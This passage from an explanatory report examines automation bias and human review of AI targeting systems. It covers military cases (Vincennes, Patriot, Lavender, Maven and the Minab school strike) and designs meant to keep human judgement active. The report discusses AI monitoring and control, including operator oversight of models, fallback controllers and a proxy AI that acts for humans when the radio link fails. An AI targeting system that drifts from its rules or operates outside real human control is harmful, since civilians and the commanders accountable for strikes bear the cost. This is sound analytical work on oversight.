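Australian researchers found that people sometimes ignore AI altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre, based on realistic simulations,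 also concludes that people may give an AI tool's data no weight. Ignoring a tool prevents automation bias, but it also means the tool can't help people avoid mistakes. Scenes where people can't tell a rifle from a spade would be a better test, because people would need more help.

### A day of 200 recommendations

The number of mistakes that get through depends on the volume of work as well as the reviewer. Suppose a targeting program makes 200 recommendations a day and 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a hurried reviewer catches 20%. Each also rejects 5% of the 180 sound recommendations. These figures are illustrative.

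| | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful reviewer | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Hurried reviewer | 16 | 9 | 25 |

If all errors count equally, the hurried reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because she rejects 4 wrong recommendations and 9 sound ones. Her work is still worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation is more than 2.25 times (9/4) as bad as rejecting a sound one, as it may well be when people live next to the target. But because 9 of her 13 rejections are mistaken, a commander who looks only at her rejections may decide that she is an obstacle and press her to approve more.

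Now suppose the program makes 400 recommendations a day, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers still have ten hours in total. Their time for each recommendation falls from three minutes to 90 seconds.

| What happens to the review | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers still catch 60% | 16 | 18 |
| The catch rate halves to 30% | 28 | 18 |
| The catch rate falls to 20% | 32 | 18 |
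| Reviewers check a random 200 carefully and discard the rest | 8 | 189 |

When the number of recommendations doubles, reviewers have half as much time for each. Even if they still catch the same share of mistakes, twice as many get through. If the catch rate instead falls in proportion to the time available, they catch 12 mistakes a day however many recommendations arrive. Every additional mistake gets through, so at 1,000 recommendations a day they would miss 88. In the last row, only 8 mistakes get through, but half of the program's output is discarded, which few commanders would accept after paying for the program.

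Real increases in volume could be far larger. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. A staff working around the clock would go from having more than three and a half days for each target to less than half an hour.

More accurate software would help, even if it made reviewers less attentive. Suppose that only 1% of the recommendations are wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust the program and, because of this automation bias, catches just 20% of the mistakes. With 200 recommendations a day, fewer than two mistakes would get through, compared with eight under the older program and its more careful reviewer. But the army would lose this gain if it used the new program to make 1,000 recommendations a day, because eight mistakes would then get through again.

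None of these totals includes errors of omission. If the program fails to detect ten launchers, or a family in the next house, a reviewer who checks only its recommendations won't find them, however long the review takes.

### Training, explanations and confidence scores

The West Point results are the best evidence here that training might reduce automation bias, but they don't prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their courses, and Kahn and colleagues did not test them before and after training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little training could increase the bias by moving people from ignorance to overconfidence, but this is also uncertain because the curve compares different people instead of following the same people as they learn. An army could test whether training helps by giving a course to a random half of its reviewers and then testing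 all of them with some recommendations it knows are wrong.

Training probably can't make up for a confusing interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Explanations may increase reliance without improving judgement. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. The researchers consider this an improvement, and their abstract describes people's evaluations as more thoughtful. It is an improvement when the recommendations are sound, but explanations that make people more willing to approve wrong ones will cause more wrong strikes. The published summaries don't report a test of that case. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase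 misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI.

An explanation is more useful when the reviewer can check it against something else. "Long object under a tarpaulin, parked near an earlier launch site" sounds convincing but could describe a bread truck. If the explanation also gives the times when the truck stopped, the reviewer can check the footage from those times to see what people unloaded. This fits a finding, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that the designs most effective against automation bias get people to verify the output independently. It may also help explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant average benefit from explanations, since experiments that mix explanations people can check with ones they can't could hide the benefit of the first kind.

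Statements about a system's reliability can also change how people behave. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment whether the advice was correct was random, so the statement contained no information about which advice to follow. The cadets' response would help them in service only if such statements reflected honest tests under similar conditions.

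Many programs also attach a confidence score to each recommendation, which could help a hurried reviewer decide which ones to check. Suppose that 50 of the 200 recommendations have low scores and that these include 14 of the 20 mistakes. If she checks only those 50, she has four times as long for each. If the extra time lets her catch 60% of the mistakes among them, she catches about eight, twice as many as when she hurried through all 200. But if the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 50 will contain only about five mistakes and she will catch three, fewer than before. An enemy who discovers which decoys get high scores can also use more of them, because she doesn't check high-scoring recommendations.

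## What happened when these systems were used in war?

Errors are harder to identify in war than in experiments on reviewers, where researchers plant the wrong recommendations themselves. People usually learn of a wartime error from wreckage, recordings and an inquiry, and sometimes they never learn of it. The best-documented cases come from missile warning and air defence, which armed forces automated first. More recent cases involve software that recommends targets, and governments have published much less about them.

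### Petrov and the false warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system for detecting American nuclear launches signalled that one missile was on its way, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received it. The staff who watched the satellite images could not confirm a launch, and ground radars would not detect any missiles until they came over the horizon several minutes later. Petrov had no power to fire back, but he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false.

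Petrov later explained that an American surprise attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. He also said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the sensors had misidentified as rocket exhaust. By his account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

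Arithmetic shows why Petrov had reason to doubt a "highly reliable" alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, that an attack always sets off the alarm, and that false alarms occur on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, the same alarm would be about ten times as likely to be real as false. The starting probability has to come from knowledge of politics, which the satellite could not supply. Petrov's task was harder than the first calculation suggests, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month and relations with Washington were very bad.

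The evidence does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. Officers above him could also have doubted the warning, and nobody knows what they would have done. The story also depends heavily on Petrov and his former commander, who made it public only in the 1990s.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar and picked up signals from its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with an identifying code. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

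The ship's recordings differed from what people in its control room told one another.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner | Speeding up |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

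Aegis had the right data but presented some of it badly. It showed the aircraft's height as a number on a small screen but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to remember an earlier number and compare. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment querying that spot. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Later reconstructions suggest this was another cause, because anyone who asked about the old number would have heard the wrong height.

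Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew dismissed a correct identification is a little too simple. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. It held the information from which a calm crew could have worked this out, and one officer did suggest that it was a commercial flight.

The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It found that stress and fixation on an expected attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. It also recommended showing height on the large displays. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, judged that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him. But the published findings were incomplete, and four years later Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

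### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object by its speed, height and path. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide and no working link to the headquarters, which might have recognised the aircraft as friendly. They fired and killed both airmen.

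A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

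Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after his instruments warned that a radar had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) attributes this to a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by interference between radars. A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, and the people on the loop did not realise that readying the launchers removed the last barrier to a launch.

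John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for the US Army, studied the human side of these accidents. He concluded that automation had turned operators into supervisors, but the army had not prepared them for the change. Crews practised fast, fixed drills against missile attacks, and their training encouraged them to trust the software. They had little practice in questioning the computer's classifications, even though earlier tests had shown that it tended to misclassify aircraft. Hawley argued that supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one, because the supervisor must understand how it fails. The army made the problem worse by routinely moving soldiers to new posts before they became experts. In a 2017 paper, Hawley still considered the training inadequate.

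The Patriot looks much more dangerous to friendly aircraft when its errors are counted per engagement than per flight. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, of which eight were confirmed successes and one was a probable success. Adding the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft gives eleven engagements, 18% of which hit a friendly aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the system destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The rate per engagement matters to a crew deciding whether to trust a warning, while a pilot would care more about the rate per flight.

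### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two much-discussed targeting systems in Gaza. One of them, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine of this kind had produced 100 targets a day, up from 50 per year previously, and that the military had attacked about half of the machine's targets.

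Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

According to these officers, a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers said commanders approved wide use of the system after a check of several hundred names found it was right about 90% of the time. They said it wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants,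 and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

If the 10% error rate held for everyone marked, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That total is uncertain because the officers said the cut-off score changed with the demand for targets, and a lower cut-off would probably let in more errors. The reports don't establish how many of the people marked were attacked.

Even if Lavender had identified every target correctly, much of the reported harm could still have happened under the rules people had set. The officers said that the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and that it often attacked men at home with their families. Accurate prediction can also lead to attacks that kill many civilians. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israel had used an AI tool on phone calls to help locate a Hamas commander,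 Ibrahim Biari, and that the strikes killed him and more than 125 civilians.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In both accounts a person approves each target, but they differ on whether that person did any real checking. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one could settle this, but no independent investigator with access to them has published findings.

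### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

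Maven contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over Claude's military use shortly before the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck, but they may not have been the same targets, and analysts may already have listed the ones Claude suggested.

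Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. He said the software helped staff work through vast amounts of information while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, but news organisations documented wrecked civilian buildings. Nobody has published how many of Maven's suggestions staff rejected, or how many of those they accepted were wrong.

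The only widely circulated accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures measure how well an earlier version recognised objects in images, so they are a poor guide to a system that also draws on databases of known sites, where an entry can be wrong even if the software reads it correctly.

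CNN reported in September 2026 that an American special operations intelligence report, written partly with AI, had claimed in the spring that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft for an operation to intercept the ship were already in the air when people checked further and found that the claim was false.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, some of whom were directly involved in an unpublished internal Pentagon inquiry.

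The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

Evidence of the mistake had existed for years. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, but images from 2019 should have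 included the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the images were older or less detailed than the report suggests, or nobody recognised what they showed.

An officer who saw only the old record had little reason to object. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point, and its sources blamed people for the error. Specialists can check a site for changes by comparing old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

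The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described many small failures. The White House wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to check targets. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. That review was customary but not required, and it might not have caught the error.

They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, claims that such platforms have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further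 checks. It describes these platforms in general, so it does not establish what Centcom's version did in February. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, which suggests that the earlier version lacked this check, at least in the same form.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Strong, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
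| The database wrongly listed the site as military | Strong: officials' accounts fit the commercial images |
| The site went through Maven | Officials say so, but the Pentagon has released no records |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials say so, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI model picked out or ranked the school | Not established |
| Staff working without Maven would have noticed the school | Not established |
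| A machine ordered the strike by itself | No public evidence |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also distinguishes a machine that decides from one that takes part in a human process. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

The wrong classification existed before the war, so a staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can still amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. A higher volume of strikes could do this even if the software introduced no errors of its own. If one entry in 500 is dangerously out of date, a day with 50 strikes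 has about a one-in-ten chance of hitting such a site, while a day with 1,000 strikes will hit two on average. But people ordered the huge opening attack, and without Maven they might have ordered it anyway and accepted even less checking.

Official findings have been slow to appear. Reuters reported on 5 March that a first internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A week later, more than 120 members of Congress asked about Maven's role, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, but had not settled on a date (The Straits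 Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, and it does not seem to have released the report since.

United Nations investigators reported in September that they had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the investigators' report is not binding. Their conclusion does not depend on what Maven did, since the duty to verify a target applies whether or not software proposed it.

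### The hearing on targeting speed

Minab was a major concern at the Washington hearing of 16 September 2026, where critics warned about the speed of AI targeting. Oliverio reports that witnesses also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing appears to be the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission.

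The officials' statement that the opening order compressed the time for finalising targets supports the witnesses better than the pace of attack does. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is at least one every 86 seconds on average, but this does not show how long anyone spent checking them. Planners had chosen many of the targets before the war, and several teams could check different ones at once.

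No incoming missile forced that deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished a rush to hit pre-planned targets from decisions in active combat, especially in an operation "launched by choice". Planners who want to check 1,000 sites can start later or strike fewer of them. Waiting carries military risk, because Iran might have used the time to move its forces or attack first. But the building in Minab was a fixed target, and a current photograph would have shown the playground.

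### Why the cases are not a sample

Some of the cases fit a simple table.

| | People acted on the machine's output | People rejected or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| **The information was right** | The Patriot's missile interceptions | The Vincennes |
| **The information was wrong** | The Tornado, Minab | Petrov, the Chinese ship |

Telling crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped flight 655, where the computer's record was correct. The opposite instruction could have been disastrous in Petrov's bunker. Lavender does not fit in the table because the reports describe both correct and incorrect marks and give only a disputed estimate of the number of each.

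The number of entries in each cell doesn't show how often that outcome occurs. When a correct warning leads to a correct shot, nobody holds an inquiry, so the top left cell is nearly empty however often this happens. The Patriot's successes are well documented largely because experts reviewed its performance after the shootdowns. Mistakes that people catch also tend to stay out of the public record. If reviewers stopped 90 of 100 bad recommendations and inquiries examined only the other ten, a reader of those inquiries would conclude that reviewers never stop bad recommendations.

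Secrecy makes this worse, since calculating an error rate requires both the number of mistakes and the total number of recommendations. Some of these numbers may not exist even in classified files. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of the ten officials surveyed about military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

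The number of deaths does not show what caused them either. On 1 September 2026, an explosion killed five people at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran. According to press reports cited in a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026), American aircraft had probably aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one had missed. If so, the planners may have chosen the right target and the weapon then failed. Someone who knew only that an American strike had killed civilians in a war fought with Maven might easily have blamed the software.

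## How can a team be designed to keep human judgement active?

Designers can keep a reviewer's judgement active by changing what she sees, when she sees it and what happens if she is unsure. Telling people to trust machines more, or less, would have prevented only some of the wartime mistakes. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, discuss this problem in terms of meaningful human control, a disputed standard that many states and campaigners want for decisions to use force. One premise of the standard is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, is not exercising acceptable control. The reviewer therefore needs a task that the machine has not already done.

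### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The simplest change is to hide the program's label until the reviewer has recorded her own answer. In the truck example, the officer watches the footage and enters "launcher", "harmless" or "cannot tell", and only then sees the label. The label can't influence what she looks for, and the army gets a record of what she would have decided alone. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such steps to medicine and aviation, and lists as examples checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis.

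*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some conditions the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing conditions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

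| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the damage from bad suggestions, although people did better with no AI on the questions where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also gained less from good suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

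A smaller experiment tested professionals on their own kind of work. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags with the image, and eight had to decide before seeing them. Those who decided first marked 65% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71% in the other group. Both groups spent about the same time on each image. Accuracy was 90% for those who decided first, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone.

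On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who decided before seeing the AI's answer were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Chance could explain differences this small. If they are real and all errors count equally, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Because following a wrong "launcher" label can kill a family, a commander might still want people to decide first when the program is wrong less often than that.

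Hiding the label also doesn't settle what to do when the officer's answer differs from the program's. The radiologists who decided first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who gave numerical estimates, moved on average about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not this improved their answer. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. An officer who behaved like them would count two people in the farmhouse, see that the program had counted eight, and settle on five without any new evidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. An officer in a hurry can also defeat the design by entering "launcher" every time.

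### The machine as critic

Staff can also write the plan themselves and use software only as a critic that checks it for faults. In the Air Force's planning trials, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, and a person had to account for the cloud. With a critic, officers choose the weapons and the software checks each choice against the forecast. The officers keep practising planning, which protects the skill they need to judge the software's objections.

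A critic that reviews plans can raise false alarms. Suppose a staff writes 20 plans, four of which have a serious fault. The critic finds three of the faults but also raises two mistaken objections to every plan, so officers must read 43 objections to find three useful ones. They may soon stop reading. If the critic raises too few objections, however, the staff may treat its silence as approval.

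Objections, like explanations, are more useful if people can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. The objection "this bridge was down in Tuesday's image" probably meets that condition if the image is attached, whereas "the route is risky" does not.

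Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of a machine critic with military staff. The nearest evidence comes from *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), in which seven health professionals assigned patients in a simulated pandemic to intensive care, a ward or home. In one version, the software gave advice and explained it when the professional decided otherwise. Many of the professionals took a conflicting recommendation as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that it represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts. A machine critic can therefore lead people to defer to it instead of reconsidering the decision themselves, especially if they misunderstand where its objections come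 from.

### A second reviewer with different evidence

A second reviewer helps most if she tends not to make the same mistakes as the first. The careful reviewer in the earlier example lets through 8 of 20 wrong recommendations. If an equally careful colleague makes independent errors, about 3 of those 8 will get past both of them. If the colleague looks at the same screen and catches only one in five of the 8, about 6 will. In both cases reviewing takes longer, and if both officers must approve, the number of sound recommendations rejected rises from 9 to about 18 of 180.

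The second reviewer should therefore work from separate data, without seeing the first reviewer's answer. In Minab, a colleague reading the same database would have found the same wrong entry, whereas a recent photograph would have shown a playground. Reviewers also need to know the origin and date of each file, because a map and a target list may both come from the same old record.

The first reviewer may not ask for help when it is needed. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first can therefore interfere with the safeguard of a second opinion, and a rule that sends every such disagreement to a second person would avoid the problem. There seems to be no published trial comparing second reviewers who use separate data with those who use the same data, so the case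 for separate data rests mainly on the calculation that independent errors are less likely to coincide.

### When should the machine pass a case to a person?

A program can decide the cases it handles well and pass on the others. It should pass a case to a person when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of delay

Expected loss is the harm from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, summed over all the mistakes. Suppose that striking a harmless truck causes 10 units of harm and missing a launcher causes 4. If the program gives a truck a 90% chance of being a launcher, striking has an expected loss of 1 (0.1 × 10) and holding fire has one of 3.6 (0.9 × 4), so striking is the program's better option. An officer who studies the footage and identifies both launchers and harmless trucks correctly 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.46 (0.1 × (1 + 3.6)).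 Waiting for her adds a loss of 0.3 on a quiet day and 2 when the drone's battery is almost flat. These figures are illustrative.

| Program's probability of a launcher | Machine's expected loss | Person's expected loss | Quiet day | Battery almost flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.97 | Machine holds fire | Machine holds fire |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.64 | Person decides | Machine holds fire |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.46 | Person decides | Machine strikes |
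| 99% | 0.1 | 0.41 | Machine strikes | Machine strikes |

Where the rule lets the machine decide, the machine substitutes for human judgement. An army that wants a person to approve every strike could let the program only discard unlikely targets and send all the others to an officer. Either way, somebody must decide in advance what numbers to assign to harm, as with the preset limit on civilian deaths.

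The rule works only if the program's probabilities are accurate. If 10% of the trucks it scores at 99% are harmless, its real expected loss on them is 1 and an officer should see them, but the rule never sends them to her. The design therefore does little to catch the most dangerous mistakes, which are those the program scores with high confidence.

The person's expected loss must also be estimated from the cases she actually receives, which tend to be hard for people too. Her expected loss rises as her queue grows. If she is so busy that her accuracy on the 90% trucks falls to 75%, her expected loss rises to 1.15, and passing them to her makes matters worse even if the delay does no harm.

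The officer may also be unable to decide, so she needs a "cannot tell" option that triggers a safe default. People may not use it enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds this reluctance even when the advice is wrong. Participants were more willing to withhold an answer when money was at stake. Commanders would have to make clear to the officer that "cannot tell" is an acceptable answer. It might also help to collect her answer before showing her the program's label.

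Van der Waa and colleagues tried a form of this design in their simulated hospital. The software allocated care to routine patients and left moral dilemmas to the professionals, such as when two people needed the last intensive-care bed. The professionals liked being able to overrule the software's allocations, but most found it hard to keep an overview. When the software gave a routine patient a bed, they had fewer options for the difficult cases. A targeting program could similarly limit people's choices by assigning the only available surveillance drone to an easy case.

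### Operators who watch the models

Feldman and colleagues propose a larger team in which commanding weapons and checking their software are separate jobs. They credit the idea to Pyrrhus, the Greek king whose soldiers fought from towers on elephants' backs while a driver controlled each animal.

In the modern version, fighters plan the mission and supervise the weapons. The weapons use a set of AI models with different architectures or training data, so that fooling one model does not defeat every weapon. A diverse group of remote AI operators monitors the models' behaviour, including the activity inside their neural networks. Their displays might show which parts of an image most affected a model's output. Ideally, several models run at the same time so that operators can compare them. If one performs poorly, the operators switch to another model or to rule-based software, or turn the AI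 off.

The models may also differ in purpose. One might avoid contact with the enemy while another attacks. Feldman and colleagues suggest that very special conditions might justify a model with unrestricted targeting. They want people to control such changes directly, with built-in time limits. Operators are accountable for judging whether the models are effective and proportionate.

Control then depends on the radio link and on how the models behave:

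1. While the link works, human operators manage the models. A proxy, which is another AI system located near the fighting, learns by shadowing them and may warn them when a weapon seems to be departing from its rules of engagement.
2. If the link fails, the proxy manages the models by following the patterns it learned from the operators in simulations, training and the current battle.
3. If the weapon's AI behaves abnormally or has gone too long without human supervision, rule-based software takes over and can withdraw the weapon. The same anomaly across a large share of the models should trigger immediate disengagement.

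The last step resembles runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit.

The paper proposes this architecture but reports no test of it. Operators may not be able to read such displays in time, and a mistaken model may look normal. If a model has learned that long shapes under tarpaulins are launchers, its network may respond to a bread truck just as it does to a real launcher. Switching models helps only if the replacement does not share the mistake. Three models that each misidentify 10% of trucks will all misidentify the same truck in about one case in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but in about one in ten if they learned the same errors from the same footage. The army must also pay to train the operators and keep several models up to date.

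### Does a proxy's imitation count as human oversight?

The argument for counting a proxy's decisions as human control is that people trained the proxy and chose when it should take over. A commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch also exercises control in advance. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a team can be under meaningful human control without a person constantly in the loop, if the team's behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines and people feel in control.

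But a proxy extrapolates from examples, unlike a commander's limits, which are instructions she can state and inspect. It has the most examples of situations that operators have met often, and the link may fail because the enemy has done something new. An operator who sees an unfamiliar vehicle can ask a colleague or decide that nobody should attack until someone knows more. A proxy may do neither unless its training included something similar. Feldman and colleagues themselves describe constructing "a semblance of human oversight", and they include the rule-based fallback partly because models can drift from their task.

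A proxy can agree with human operators at a high rate and still fail to intervene when they would. If operators intervene in 2 of every 100 engagements, a proxy that never intervenes will agree with them 98% of the time but miss every case in which they intervene. Testers would have to measure how often the proxy intervenes when operators would, using situations that were not in its training data.

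Once the link has failed, no human is in the loop, however closely the proxy imitates the people who taught it. The proxy is better described as an automatic safeguard that people designed. It seems most defensible if it can stop an attack that operators have authorised but cannot authorise one that they have not.

### Who takes the moral decisions?

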